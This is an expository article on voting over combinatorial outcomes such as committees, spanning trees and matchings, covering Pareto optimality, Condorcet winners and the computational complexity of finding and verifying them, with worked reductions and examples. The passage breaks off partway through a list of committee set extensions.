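# Condorcet winners and Pareto optimality when voters choose among combinatorial outcomes: what can be guaranteed and checked efficiently

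## What does it mean to vote on whole outcomes?

Social choice theory studies how a group can turn its members' preferences into one collective decision. In the standard case, each voter ranks a few candidates and a voting rule picks a winner. The field commonly applies two tests to the winner. Pareto optimality requires that no other candidate is at least as good for every voter and better for at least one. The Condorcet criterion, which dates to the Marquis de Condorcet's work of 1785, requires that the winner survive a head-to-head majority vote against each other candidate. With five candidates, a person can carry out both tests by hand.

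Some group decisions are harder because the outcome has several parts that must fit together. A club that elects a committee picks k people out of m candidates. A town that holds several referendums on one day chooses yes or no on each issue. A group of homeowners may have to decide which cables to lay so that a network reaches every house. If the houses are the vertices of a graph and the possible cables are its edges, they need a spanning tree, which is a set of edges that connects all the vertices and contains no loop. Another kind of outcome is a matching, a set of edges no two of which share an endpoint. *Single-Winner Voting on Matchings* (Boehmer and Dierking, 2026) gives the example of a firm that assigns applicants to internships. Each applicant is eligible for some of the posts, and each member of the management board prefers a different assignment. The board members vote on the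 entire assignment but are not part of it, whereas most research on matching concerns people who care about their own partner or post.

Here an *outcome* is one complete feasible structure and counts as a single candidate. Its *parts* are the committee members, the positions on the issues ("yes on issue 3"), or the edges.

There are far too many outcomes to list on a ballot. Fifty candidates for ten seats allow about 10.3 billion committees, and twenty yes-no issues allow 1,048,576 slates. If a cable can join any two of ten houses, there are 100 million spanning trees. Ten applicants can be assigned to ten posts in 3,628,800 ways, counting only assignments that fill every post. Darmann, Klamler and Pferschy, in *Computing Spanning Trees in a Social Choice Context*, start from the premise that ranking all spanning trees is infeasible even for small graphs. Jérôme Lang and Lirong Xia, in their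 chapter of the *Handbook of Computational Social Choice* (Brandt, Conitzer and colleagues, 2016), put the limit for a voter at a few dozen options, and five yes-no issues already produce 32.

Lang and Xia also consider two simple ways around this and find problems with both. Voters could name only their favourite outcome, and the outcome with the most votes would win. But ten yes-or-no issues make 1,024 possible outcomes, so a hundred voters may well all name different ones. Alternatively, voters could choose from a shortlist, but whoever drew it up would have a great deal of power over the result.

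### From a short ballot to a full ranking

Usually, each voter submits a short ballot and a fixed rule fills in the rest of the ranking. The ballot B(v) of voter v may be the voter's ideal outcome or a set of parts that the voter approves. When the group votes on a matching, B(v) is itself a matching. When it votes on a committee, B(v) is usually a set of approved candidates, which may be larger or smaller than the committee.

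The rule that fills in the ranking most directly counts shared parts. Under *overlap utility*, the utility that voter v gets from outcome X is

u(v, X) = αᵥ · |B(v) ∩ X| + βᵥ, with αᵥ > 0.

Here |B(v) ∩ X| is the number of parts the ballot and the outcome share, and αᵥ and βᵥ are numbers that may differ between voters. Boehmer and Dierking call this affine utility. A voter strictly prefers the outcome with the larger overlap and is indifferent when the overlaps are equal.

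The values of αᵥ and βᵥ never affect how voter v ranks outcomes. For any two outcomes X and Y, βᵥ cancels in the difference, so u(v, X) − u(v, Y) = αᵥ · (|B(v) ∩ X| − |B(v) ∩ Y|). Since αᵥ is positive, the difference in utility has the same sign as the difference in overlap. Boehmer and Dierking prove this as a lemma and then set αᵥ = 1 and βᵥ = 0 whenever only rankings matter, which is the case for both Pareto optimality and the Condorcet criterion. The values do matter when utilities are added across voters, because a voter with a large αᵥ then has more weight.

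Overlap is closely related to Hamming distance, which counts the parts in which two sets differ. *An impossibility result for strongly group-strategyproof multi-winner approval-based voting* (2024) includes the identity d(Q, T) = |Q| + |T| − 2|Q ∩ T|. All committees of size k have k members, all spanning trees of a graph with n vertices have n − 1 edges, and all slates on p issues have p positions. For a given ballot, the first two terms are therefore constant in these settings, and an outcome is closer to the ballot exactly when it overlaps more with it. Matchings can differ in size, so the two measures can rank them differently. A voter whose ideal is the single edge a is indifferent between {a} and {a, c} under overlap utility, which does not penalize unrequested edges, but {a, c} is further from the ideal in Hamming distance.

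Overlap utility makes two assumptions about voters. The first is that a voter values all the parts on their ballot equally. Boehmer and Dierking note that their complexity results still hold if each voter instead gives every edge its own value and adds the values up. *How hard is it to tell which is a Condorcet committee?* (Darmann, 2013) also uses such sums, with either approval scores of 0 or 1 or Borda scores, under which a candidate earns one point for every candidate the voter ranks below it. The second, much stronger assumption is that the value of a part does not depend on which other parts are in the outcome. The model therefore cannot represent a voter who wants the swimming pool only if the town does not build the tennis court.

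Boehmer and Dierking also study two models in which a voter simply approves or disapproves an outcome, with utility 1 or 0.

- Under *one-edge approval*, u(v, X) = 1 if |B(v) ∩ X| ≥ 1, and 0 otherwise. One shared part is enough. (The name comes from matchings, but the definition works for any structure.)
- Under *κ-missing approval*, u(v, X) = 1 if |B(v) ∖ X| ≤ κ, and 0 otherwise. The voter tolerates the loss of at most κ parts of the ballot, where κ is a whole number, 0 or more, that applies to all voters alike.

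With κ = 0, a voter approves only outcomes that contain their entire ballot. A larger κ makes voters more forgiving, and a voter who lists κ parts or fewer approves every outcome, even the empty one. If every ballot has exactly κ + 1 parts, κ-missing approval is the same as one-edge approval, because missing at most κ of the κ + 1 parts means getting at least one.

All three models assume that voters care only about the overlap between ballot and outcome, but other assumptions are possible. *Computing and Testing Pareto Optimal Committees* (Aziz, Lang and Monnot, 2018) lets voters rank individual candidates and compares five ways of extending such a ranking to committees. One judges a committee by its best member, and another by its worst. Suppose one voter ranks four candidates a, b, c, d, another ranks them d, c, b, a, and there are two seats. If voters look at the best member, the committee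 {a, d} gives both of them their favourite, and it is the only Pareto optimal choice. If they look at the worst member, both prefer {b, c} to {a, d}. Whether a committee is Pareto optimal therefore depends on how ballots are turned into preferences. When voters only divide candidates into approved and disapproved, the best-member rule amounts to one-edge approval.

### Two criteria, each in a weak and a strong form

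An outcome is *weakly Pareto optimal* if no other outcome is strictly better for every voter, and *strongly Pareto optimal* if no other outcome is better for some voter and worse for none. The names are easy to mix up because Boehmer and Dierking, like many others, speak of a "strong improvement" when every voter gains and a "weak improvement" when some voter gains and none loses. Strong optimality is thus the absence of weak improvements. Outcomes of both kinds always exist. If we start from any outcome and keep moving to a weak improvement while there is one, some voter gains and none loses at each step, so we never return to an earlier outcome. Since the number of outcomes is finite, the process stops, and it stops at a strongly optimal outcome, which is also weakly optimal.

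Under the Condorcet criterion, outcome X wins against outcome Y if more voters strictly prefer X to Y than strictly prefer Y to X, and the two tie if the numbers are equal. A *weak Condorcet winner* wins or ties against every other outcome. A *strong Condorcet winner* wins against every other outcome. There can be only one strong winner, since two would have to beat each other, but there can be many weak ones.

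There may also be no winner of either kind. Condorcet discovered that majority preferences can form a cycle. If three voters rank three options a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b, then one majority prefers a to b, another prefers b to c, and a third prefers c to a. The same can happen with committees. Darmann gives an election with seven candidates in which each voter approves three. The committees {a, b} and {a, c} are both weak Condorcet winners among committees of two, but every committee of three loses to another. For instance, {a, b, c} loses to {a, d, g} by five votes to four.

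The four properties form a chain. Each implies the next:

strong Condorcet winner ⇒ weak Condorcet winner ⇒ strongly Pareto optimal ⇒ weakly Pareto optimal.

The first implication holds because an outcome that wins every comparison wins or ties every comparison. For the step from Condorcet to Pareto, suppose X is not strongly Pareto optimal. Then some Y is better for at least one voter and worse for none. In a vote between them, Y gets at least one vote and X gets none, so X is not a weak Condorcet winner. The last implication holds when there is at least one voter, because an outcome that is strictly better for everybody is then better for somebody and worse for nobody.

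The middle step depends on leaving indifferent voters out of the count. If Y needed the support of more than half of all voters to beat X, then Y would not beat X when one voter out of five preferred Y and the other four were indifferent, so X could be unbeaten without being Pareto optimal. Some definitions of a Condorcet winner loosely refer to "a majority of voters", so it is worth checking how a paper counts indifferent voters. Darmann's formal definition avoids the problem because it compares the number of voters who find X at least as good as Y with the number who find Y at least as good as X, so indifferent voters are counted on both sides and cancel.

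Terms for the weak and strong notions also vary. Boehmer and Dierking first describe Condorcet winners as outcomes that defeat all others, but later as outcomes that "win (or tie)". Darmann adds an S to the abbreviation for the decision problem about the strong property, but uses no letter for "weak" in the abbreviation for the other. In the literature on matchings, a matching is called "popular" if no other matching beats it in a majority vote, which is the weak notion.

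For committees, "Condorcet" can also refer to different properties. Darmann contrasts the definition above, which goes back to Peter Fishburn, with one by William Gehrlein, who calls a committee a Condorcet committee if each member beats each non-member in a majority vote between the two. A third definition requires only that, for each non-member, a majority prefers at least one committee member to that non-member. Only Fishburn's definition treats the committee as a single candidate.

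An outcome's *utilitarian welfare* is the sum of the voters' utilities, and its *egalitarian welfare* is the utility of the worst-off voter. In the approval models, utilitarian welfare is the number of approving voters, and egalitarian welfare is 1 if every voter approves and 0 otherwise.

### Five voters and a path

These notions can differ even in a very small case. Applicant 1 is eligible only for post A, while applicant 2 is eligible for posts A and B. The three possible edges are a, which puts applicant 1 in post A; b, which puts applicant 2 in post A; and c, which puts applicant 2 in post B. They form a path with b in the middle, so there are five matchings: the empty one, {a}, {b}, {c} and {a, c}. Of five board members, three have {b} as their ideal and two have {a, c}. The table gives the utilities with αᵥ = 1 and βᵥ = 0, and the number of board members who approve each matching in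 two of the approval models.

| Matching | Overlap utility of each of the three who want {b} | Overlap utility of each of the two who want {a, c} | Total overlap utility | Approvals, one-edge | Approvals, 1-missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| empty | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| {a} | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| {b} | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| {c} | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| {a, c} | 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 5 |

Under overlap utility, {b} is the strong Condorcet winner. It beats {a}, {c} and {a, c} by three votes to two each, and the empty matching by three to none. But {a, c} has a higher total utility, 4 against 3, and fills both posts, while {b} leaves applicant 1 without a post and post B without an intern. Majority voting ignores how much each voter gains or loses. Choosing {b} over {a, c} loses two edges for each of the two minority voters, while choosing {a, c} over {b} would lose one edge for each of the three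 majority voters.

The total is not necessarily the better guide, though. If αᵥ is 2 instead of 1 for the three voters who want {b}, the total for {b} rises to 6 and exceeds the total for {a, c}. No voter's ranking has changed, and {b} is the strong Condorcet winner either way. Comparing totals requires a judgement about how much one voter's edge is worth relative to another's, and these ballots do not contain that information.

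The same table shows that weak Pareto optimality can be easy to satisfy. A matching that made all five voters strictly better off than under the empty matching would have to contain b for the first group and a or c for the second, but b shares an endpoint with both. The empty matching is therefore weakly Pareto optimal, even though it appoints no one. It is not strongly Pareto optimal, because {b} helps three voters and hurts none. The strongly Pareto optimal matchings are {b} and {a, c}, since any change from {b} takes b from the first group and any change from {a, c} takes at least one edge from the second. The last two implications in the chain do not reverse, because {a, c} is strongly Pareto optimal but loses to {b}, and the empty matching is only weakly Pareto optimal.

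Now suppose the same five people vote under 1-missing approval. The three who want {b} have only one edge on their ballots and are allowed to miss one, so they approve every matching. The two who want {a, c} approve any matching that contains a or c. All five voters therefore approve {a}, {c} and {a, c}, and three approve {b} and the empty matching. The three matchings with unanimous approval tie with one another and beat the other two, so they are weak Condorcet winners. There is no strong Condorcet winner, so the first implication in the chain does not reverse either.

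More surprisingly, {b} was the strong Condorcet winner and is now not even strongly Pareto optimal, because {a} is better for two voters and worse for none. Only the interpretation of the ballots has changed. Under one-edge approval, {b} is again the strong Condorcet winner, with three approvals against at most two for any other matching.

We can settle this example by looking at five rows. With ten applicants and ten posts, the table would have millions of rows, and the question is whether an algorithm can avoid writing it out.

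### What a computer can be expected to do

Complexity theory sorts problems by how the time to solve them grows with the length of the input. An algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of that length, such as its square or cube. The input here is the graph or list of candidates, together with the ballots. It is short and does not include the list of outcomes. An algorithm that goes through all the outcomes takes exponentially many steps, so it does not count as efficient.

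The classes below contain decision problems, which are questions with a yes or no answer. Brandt and colleagues give the standard definitions in the introduction to their handbook.

P is the class of decision problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. NP is the class in which every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, even if the proof is hard to find. For example, the question "Does this graph contain a route that goes through every vertex exactly once and returns to the start?" is in NP because the route itself is the proof. The class coNP contains the problems in which every "no" answer has a short proof that can be checked in polynomial time. "Does this graph have no such route?" is in coNP because a route proves that the answer is "no".

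A problem is *hard* for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it, so a quick method for solving it would give a quick method for every problem in the class. It is *complete* for the class if it also belongs to the class. Almost everyone in the field believes that P and NP differ, though nobody has proved it. If they do differ, no polynomial-time algorithm exists for any NP-complete or coNP-complete problem.

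There are three tasks for each criterion: deciding whether an outcome with the property exists (*existence*), finding one (*construction*), and testing whether a proposed outcome has the property (*verification*).

Verifying that an outcome X is Pareto optimal or a Condorcet winner is in coNP, for both the weak and strong forms, because a single rival outcome is enough to refute a false claim. X is not weakly Pareto optimal if everyone strictly prefers some rival, and not strongly Pareto optimal if somebody prefers a rival that nobody likes less. X is not a weak Condorcet winner if a rival beats it in a majority vote, and not a strong one if a rival beats or ties with it. Checking the rival is easy in all these cases. One confirms that it is feasible (it has k members, or it connects all the vertices without a loop, or no two of its edges share an endpoint), computes each voter's utility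 for the two outcomes, and counts how many voters prefer each. For matchings, the number of steps is roughly proportional to the number of voters times the number of edges.

No single rival can prove that X is Pareto optimal, because the claim is about all of them. Under overlap utility, verifying either Pareto optimality or the Condorcet criterion is coNP-complete for both committees and matchings, so every "yes" would have a short proof only if NP and coNP were equal, which few people expect.

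A Pareto-optimal outcome always exists. A Condorcet winner exists if there is an outcome X such that no outcome Y beats X, and a strong winner exists if some X beats every other Y. Checking a given X is itself a coNP problem, so X does not serve as the short proof that NP requires. The existence question instead belongs to Σ₂ᵖ, the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. This class contains the problems in which a proof of a "yes" answer could be checked in polynomial time with the help of an NP oracle, an imaginary device that answers any NP question in a single step. Here the oracle needs to answer only whether some Y beats X or, in the strong case, whether some other Y beats or ties X. Σ₂ᵖ contains both NP and coNP and is probably larger than either.

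These upper bounds hold for all four structures and all three utility models because the argument requires only that feasibility and utilities be easy to compute. Particular cases can be much easier. In the simplest case, as Darmann points out, the committee has size one, and testing for a Condorcet winner takes polynomial time because it is ordinary majority voting between the proposed candidate and each of the others.

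## How hard is it to find the outcome that satisfies the most voters, or all of them?

A group could look for the outcome with the highest utilitarian welfare (the voters' total utility) or the highest egalitarian welfare (the worst-off voter's utility), rather than comparing outcomes in pairs. The corresponding decision problems are to determine whether some outcome has welfare of at least k. Both are in NP, because such an outcome is itself a short proof that the answer is yes. Most of the later results on Pareto optimality and Condorcet winners build on one of these two problems. For matchings, Boehmer and Dierking determine which cases have polynomial-time algorithms and which are NP-complete.

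### Adding up the overlaps

Under overlap utility, an edge adds the same amount to the total whatever else the outcome contains. Every voter v whose ballot includes edge e gains αᵥ from it, and nobody else gains anything. Each edge therefore has a fixed weight:

w(e) = the sum of αᵥ over all voters v with e ∈ B(v).

If every αᵥ is 1, the weight is the number of voters who want the edge. The total utility of outcome X is

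Σᵥ u(v, X) = Σᵥ αᵥ · |B(v) ∩ X| + Σᵥ βᵥ = (the sum of w(e) over the edges e in X) + Σᵥ βᵥ.

The first step uses the definition of overlap utility. The second groups the count of shared edges by edge instead of by voter. Since the sum of the βᵥ is the same for every outcome, the best outcome is the feasible set of edges with the greatest total weight.

For matchings, this is the maximum-weight matching problem, for which Jack Edmonds published a polynomial-time algorithm in 1965. In the path example from the previous section, edges a, b and c have weights 2, 3 and 2, and the best matching is {a, c} with weight 4. Always taking the heaviest available edge would select b, which blocks both a and c. Edmonds' algorithm can correct such a choice by exchanging edges along paths that alternate between chosen and unchosen edges, here replacing b with a and c. Cycles with an odd number of edges complicate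 the search, so the algorithm temporarily shrinks each one it finds to a single vertex.

The algorithm also yields a proof that its answer is the best possible. In this example, the proof assigns the number 2 to post A and to applicant 2, and 0 to the other two vertices of the path. No edge weighs more than the sum of the numbers at its ends (2 for a, 4 for b, 2 for c). A matching uses each vertex at most once, so no matching can weigh more than the sum of all the numbers, which is 4. The matching {a, c} weighs exactly 4. Numbers on vertices are enough when the graph has two sides, such as applicants and posts. In general graphs, the proof also needs numbers on odd sets of vertices. For example, in a triangle whose edges all weigh 1, the vertex numbers must add up to at least 1.5, although the best matching weighs only 1.

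Edmonds' algorithm takes on the order of |W|²·|E| steps, where |W| is the number of vertices and |E| the number of edges. Later algorithms have better bounds. *An Experimental Evaluation of Maximum Weighted Matching Algorithms* (Alfaraj and Al-Herz, 2026) compares a version of Edmonds' method with a theoretically faster one by Harold Gabow on graphs with up to 55 million vertices. Gabow's was faster on all 24 graphs built with dense two-sided or odd-cycle structures, but slower on 74 of the other 75. For a board that assigns interns, the choice of algorithm hardly matters, because collecting the ballots will take longer than computing the best matching.

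The same sum works for the other structures, and the optimisation is even simpler. For a committee, the group takes the k candidates with the greatest weight, which is ordinary approval voting when every αᵥ is 1. For a slate of yes-no issues, it takes the heavier position on each issue. For a spanning tree, it can use Kruskal's algorithm, which goes through the edges from heaviest to lightest and adds each one unless it would close a loop. Darmann and colleagues' paper on computing spanning trees gives a bound of order m + n log n for n vertices and m edges, once the group has ranked the edges.

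They also prove that the set of best trees depends only on how the scores rank the edges, not on how far apart the scores are. For matchings, the gaps between scores can matter too. In the path example, doubling αᵥ for the three voters who want b changes the best matching from {a, c} to {b}, although b is the heaviest edge in both cases.

### Satisfying everyone when voters tolerate one loss

Under the approval models, maximising egalitarian welfare comes down to whether some outcome has unanimous approval. For κ-missing approval the difficulty depends on κ.

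If κ = 0, a matching that everyone approves must contain the union of all the ballots. Such a matching exists exactly when no two edges in the union share an endpoint, and the union is then one. In the path example, the union of {b} and {a, c} contains a and b, which both use post A, so the board cannot satisfy everyone.

If κ = 1, each voter may lose one edge, and different voters may lose different ones. Trying every combination of losses would take exponentially many steps. Boehmer and Dierking avoid this by translating the question into 2-SAT, the problem of deciding whether variables can be set to true or false so that every clause in a given list is true. Each clause is an "or" of two literals, and a literal is a variable or its negation.

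The translation has one variable xₑ for each edge e, which is true if e is in the matching. It has two kinds of clause:

- For every two edges e and f that share an endpoint, the clause (¬xₑ ∨ ¬x_f) rules out choosing both. Together, these clauses ensure that the chosen edges form a matching.
- For every voter and every two edges e and f on that voter's ballot, the clause (xₑ ∨ x_f) rules out leaving out both. A voter whose clauses are all true has lost at most one edge, since two lost edges would make the clause for that pair false.

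The satisfying assignments are therefore exactly the matchings that everyone approves. The formula is also fairly small. With ten applicants who are all eligible for ten posts, and twenty board members who each list ten edges, it has 100 variables and 1,800 clauses, although there are millions of possible matchings.

In the path example, the shared endpoints give the clauses (¬x_a ∨ ¬x_b) and (¬x_b ∨ ¬x_c). The two voters who want {a, c} each give (x_a ∨ x_c). The three who want {b} give no clause, because a voter with only one edge on the ballot can go without it.

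An algorithm for 2-SAT can read each clause "p or q" as two implications. If p is false then q is true, and if q is false then p is true. If b is in the matching, the clause for a and b rules out a, so c must be in the matching because of the voters who want {a, c}. But the clause for b and c then rules out b, which is a contradiction. So b must be left out, and this forces no other choices. The remaining clause allows {a}, {c} and {a, c}, which are the three matchings with five approvals in the previous section's table.

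A formula has no satisfying assignment exactly when, for some variable, assuming it is true implies it is false, and assuming it is false implies it is true. *A Linear-Time Algorithm for Testing the Truth of Certain Quantified Boolean Formulas* (Aspvall, Plass and Tarjan, 1979) shows how to check this in time proportional to the length of the formula.

It is easy to build a case where no outcome satisfies every voter. For example, applicants 1 and 2 are both eligible for posts A and B. One board member wants 1 in A and 2 in B, and another wants the reverse. Each edge in the first ballot shares an endpoint with both edges in the second, so at least one member always gets neither edge and disapproves.

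The translation works because the rule for matchings and the voters' wishes both concern pairs of edges. Slates of yes-no issues have this property too, since the only forbidden combination is "yes" and "no" on the same issue. Committees and spanning trees lack it, because a limit of k seats applies to the whole committee and a loop may involve any number of edges.

For both of these, satisfying everyone is already NP-complete at κ = 1. Any graph can be turned into an election whose candidates are the vertices and whose voters are the edges, with each voter approving the edge's two endpoints. A voter who can lose one of two candidates needs at least one of them on the committee. A committee of k that satisfies everyone is therefore a vertex cover, a set of k vertices that touches every edge, and Vertex Cover is NP-complete.

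For spanning trees, Darmann, Klamler and Pferschy prove in *A Maximin Approach to Finding Fair Spanning Trees* that maximising the number of approved edges that the worst-off voter gets is NP-hard if each voter approves exactly two edges. Testing whether every voter can get both edges is easy, because it only requires checking that the approved edges together contain no cycle. The hard part must therefore be testing whether every voter can get at least one, which is 1-missing approval.

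| Structure | Highest total overlap utility | Does some outcome satisfy everyone, κ = 0? | The same question, κ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee of k | the k heaviest candidates | check that the union has at most k members | NP-complete |
| Slate of yes-no issues | the heavier position on each issue | check that the union has no contradictory positions | polynomial, by 2-SAT |
| Spanning tree | Kruskal's algorithm | check that the union has no loop | NP-complete |
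| Matching | maximum-weight matching | check that no two edges in the union share an endpoint | polynomial, by 2-SAT |

The last column allows short ballots, on which a voter lists only a few parts and does not specify a complete outcome.

### From two losses on

If κ = 2, a voter is satisfied when at least one of every three edges on their ballot is in the matching. The corresponding clauses have three literals instead of two, and satisfiability with three literals per clause (3-SAT) is NP-complete. To prove that the voting problem is hard, one has to show that any method for solving it would also solve 3-SAT. Writing the voting problem as 3-SAT is not enough, because easy problems can be written that way too.

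Boehmer and Dierking do this for every κ of 2 or more, starting from (κ+1)-SAT. For each variable xᵢ, they build a gadget (a small separate piece of the graph) from two edges, eᵢ and ēᵢ, that share an endpoint, so a matching contains at most one of them. Choosing eᵢ means xᵢ is true, and choosing ēᵢ means it is false. For each clause, they create a voter whose ballot contains the edges for its literals. With κ = 2, the clause (x₁ ∨ ¬x₂ ∨ x₃) becomes a voter who wants e₁, ē₂ and e₃. This voter accepts losing two of the three edges, so they approve any matching that contains at least one.

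If some assignment makes every clause true, choosing the edge for each variable's value gives every voter at least one edge. Conversely, if every voter approves a matching, we can set each variable to true if its edge eᵢ is in the matching and to false otherwise. Every voter has at least one edge in the matching, and the corresponding literal is true, so every clause is true. A matching that everyone approves therefore exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable. For κ = 1, the same construction would not prove hardness, because it would start from 2-SAT, which is solvable in polynomial time.

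The graph in this proof is very simple. In terms of internships, each post has two eligible applicants, who are eligible for no other post. The firm could fill every post separately, so all the difficulty comes from the combinations that the board members want. Choosing between the two applicants for a post is equivalent to deciding a yes-no issue, so the proof also covers a town that votes on a slate of issues, provided that voters may leave issues blank.

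The same three-edge ballots also show that satisfying everyone is hard under one-edge approval. The voters in this proof may seem odd, since each cares about three edges and leaves the rest of the graph empty. Boehmer and Dierking therefore prove a stronger result in which every ballot is a *maximal* matching, meaning that no edge can be added to it.

The construction again has a gadget for each of the n variables, but each gadget is now a star, a set of edges that all meet at one central vertex, so a matching can contain only one of its edges. Two of the edges in each star stand for "true" and "false", and the others are fillers. Each clause has n − 2 voters instead of one, and all of them want the edges for the clause's three literals. In each of the other n − 3 stars, each of these voters wants a filler edge that no other voter wants.

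If the matching contains none of a clause's three literal edges, the clause's n − 2 voters depend on their fillers. Each of the n − 3 stars can satisfy only one of these voters, so at least one voter gets nothing. With five variables, for example, each clause has three voters but only two stars with fillers for them. So if every voter gets an edge, at least one literal of every clause is true. Conversely, a single literal edge satisfies all n − 2 voters of its clause.

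The same hardness result applies to overlap utility. With αᵥ = 1 and βᵥ = 0, a voter's utility is at least 1 exactly when the matching contains an edge from their ballot, so egalitarian welfare of at least 1 means that every voter gets such an edge. For these voters, maximising the sum of utilities is easy, but maximising the minimum is NP-complete. Each edge adds a fixed amount to the sum, while its effect on the minimum depends on whether the voters who want it already have other edges.

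### Satisfying as many voters as possible

If no outcome satisfies everyone, the group may settle for the one with the most approvals, and so the highest utilitarian welfare. Finding it is at least as hard as finding an outcome that satisfies everyone, because an outcome satisfies everyone exactly when its number of approvals equals the number of voters. The problem is therefore also NP-complete for one-edge approval and for κ-missing approval with κ ≥ 2. It is not easy for κ = 0 and κ = 1 either, even though there are quick tests for unanimity in those cases.

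For κ = 0, Boehmer and Dierking reduce from Independent Set, the NP-complete problem of deciding, given a graph H and a number μ, whether H has μ vertices no two of which are neighbours. For each edge of H between i and j, they create a separate pair of edges that share an endpoint, and label one i and the other j. Each vertex i of H becomes a voter who wants all the edges labelled i.

Since κ = 0, voter i approves a matching only if it contains all of those edges. If i and j are neighbours in H, i wants one edge of some pair and j wants the other, so no matching satisfies both. If no two voters in a set are neighbours, the edges they want form a matching. Therefore, a matching with μ approvals exists exactly when H has an independent set of size μ.

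For example, suppose H is a ring of five vertices. The result is a firm with five posts, two applicants for each post, and five board members who each insist on particular applicants for two of the posts. Each member disagrees with each neighbour on the ring about one post. At most two of the five can get what they want, because any three members include two neighbours.

The unanimity test quickly shows that no outcome satisfies everyone in such a case. It does not show which voters to leave unsatisfied, and that choice is the hard part when there are many voters. The matching with the most approvals under κ = 0 is the winner of a plurality vote in which each voter gives a point to every outcome tied for first place, so finding the plurality winner is NP-hard. Finding the winner under a Borda count, in which an outcome's score rises with its overlap, is easy because it only requires finding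 a maximum-weight matching.

For κ = 1, each voter can lose one edge and still approve, so the proof has to use up that allowance. Boehmer and Dierking add a path of three edges, c₁, c₂ and c₃, and put c₂ on the ballot of every original voter. They also add control voters who want c₁ and c₃, with one more control voter than original voters. A matching that contains c₂ can contain neither c₁ nor c₃, so every control voter loses two edges and disapproves, and at most the original voters approve.

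A matching that contains c₂ cannot meet the approval target, which is the number of control voters plus μ. In the ring example there are six control voters, so the target for μ = 2 is eight, while a matching with c₂ gets at most five approvals. Any matching that meets the target must therefore leave out c₂, so each original voter has already lost one edge and needs all the others, just as with κ = 0.

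The difference in difficulty between satisfying all voters and satisfying the most voters also appears in logic. 2-SAT, the problem of deciding whether all clauses can be true together, is easy. MAX 2-SAT, the problem of finding the largest number of clauses that can be true together, is NP-complete, as Garey, Johnson and Stockmeyer proved in the 1970s. The method for 2-SAT relies on implications that hold because every clause must be true, so it doesn't work when some clauses may be false.

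The two-edge gadgets turn MAX 2-SAT directly into a voting problem. Each clause becomes a voter who lists two edges and approves any outcome containing at least one of them, so the number of approvals equals the number of true clauses. Suppose a firm has two applicants for post A and two others for post B, and each of four board members wants a different one of the four combinations. Whichever combination the firm chooses, one member gets neither preferred applicant and the other three approve.

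These two cases are hard only when there are many voters. A small board could check, for every group of its members, whether some outcome satisfies the whole group, using the union check for κ = 0 or the 2-SAT formula for κ = 1. Any outcome that satisfies the largest such group is optimal. A computer can easily check the 1,024 groups that ten members form, but forty members form more than a trillion.

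## When can a Pareto optimal outcome be found quickly?

Pareto optimality is a weaker requirement than maximum welfare. At least one strongly optimal outcome always exists, because a chain of improvements through finitely many outcomes must end. The open question is how long it takes to find one.

Boehmer and Dierking observe that a group can find a weakly optimal outcome without any search by giving one voter their ideal. That voter cannot do strictly better, so no other outcome is strictly better for everybody. This works for every structure and utility model considered so far, but it guarantees very little. If a firm has ten posts and one board member lists a single edge, the matching with only that edge is weakly optimal, even though nine posts stay empty and the other members may have wanted to fill them all.

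Strong optimality rules out that kind of waste, but it does not make an outcome fair. If one resident wants "yes" on every issue and 99 want "no" on every issue, the all-"yes" slate is strongly optimal, since any change makes the one resident worse off.

There are three general methods for reaching a strongly optimal outcome.

### Maximise a weighted sum

An outcome X is strongly optimal if it maximises Σᵥ λᵥ · u(v, X), where each voter v has a weight λᵥ > 0. If some Y dominated X, every term of the sum would be at least as large for Y and at least one would be larger, so Y would have a higher total and X would not maximise the sum. The weights must be positive, because a voter with weight zero could gain without changing the total.

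Under overlap utility, the previous section's methods for maximizing total utility find a Pareto optimal outcome in polynomial time for all four structures. Changing the voters' weights only changes the αᵥ, not any voter's ranking, so maximizing the total with any positive weights gives a strongly Pareto optimal outcome.

Maximising a positively weighted sum of voters' utilities does not reach every Pareto optimal committee. Becker, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) show in *Fractional Pareto-Optimality in Multiwinner Voting* that a committee maximises some such sum exactly when no fractional committee dominates it. A fractional committee gives each candidate a share of a seat between 0 and 1, with the shares adding up to the committee size k, and a voter's utility is the sum of the shares of the candidates they approve.

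Here is a small case on the pattern of one of theirs, with two seats, five candidates and seven voters:

- three voters approve {c₂, c₃}, {c₂, c₄} and {c₂, c₅};
- three approve {c₁, c₃, c₄}, {c₁, c₃, c₅} and {c₁, c₄, c₅};
- one approves {c₁, c₃, c₄, c₅}.

The committee {c₁, c₂} has exactly one approved member for each voter, and every other pair leaves some voter with none, so {c₁, c₂} is strongly optimal. But half a seat each for c₂, c₃, c₄ and c₅ gives the first six voters the same utility of 1 and the seventh 1.5, so no positive weights select {c₁, c₂}. Becker and colleagues argue that such a committee is optimal because the choice is coarse. If there were two copies of every candidate and four seats, one copy each of c₂ to c₅ would dominate two copies each of c₁ and c₂.

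### Repeat improvements

The second method starts from any outcome, looks for one that dominates it, moves there and repeats. The outcome where it stops is strongly optimal. The method is quick only if it takes few steps and each step can be found quickly.

In the approval models, a sequence of improvements has at most as many steps as there are voters, because each step keeps all current approvals and adds at least one. For matchings under κ-missing approval with κ = 0 or 1, the unanimity tests of the previous section can be used to find the steps. Boehmer and Dierking start with the empty matching and, for each voter who disapproves, test whether some matching satisfies that voter and everyone who currently approves. If so, they move to it.

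One pass through the voters is enough, because a voter who is incompatible with the current approvers will still be incompatible after more voters join them.

The method can return a matching with far fewer approvals than the maximum. Suppose κ = 0 and a firm has twenty posts with two applicants for each. One board member insists on a particular applicant for every post, and twenty others each insist on the rival applicant for one post. If the method considers the member with twenty demands first, it stops at a matching with one approval, though another has twenty. Both are strongly optimal. Constructing a strongly optimal matching is easy here, while maximising approvals is NP-hard, because the method needs only a group of compatible voters that nobody else can join, which may be much smaller than the largest such group.

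Under overlap utility, the number of improvements is also modest, since each improvement raises the total overlap by at least one. But finding an improvement is as hard as testing whether the current outcome is Pareto optimal.

### Five ways to compare committees

The third method is easiest to understand for committees when voters rank the candidates, possibly with ties. A *class* is a group of candidates that a voter ranks equally. Aziz and colleagues compare two committees S and T of the same size in five ways, called set extensions.

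- *Responsive*: S is at least as good as T if the members can be paired off, one from each committee, so that the voter likes each member of S at least as much as its partner in T.
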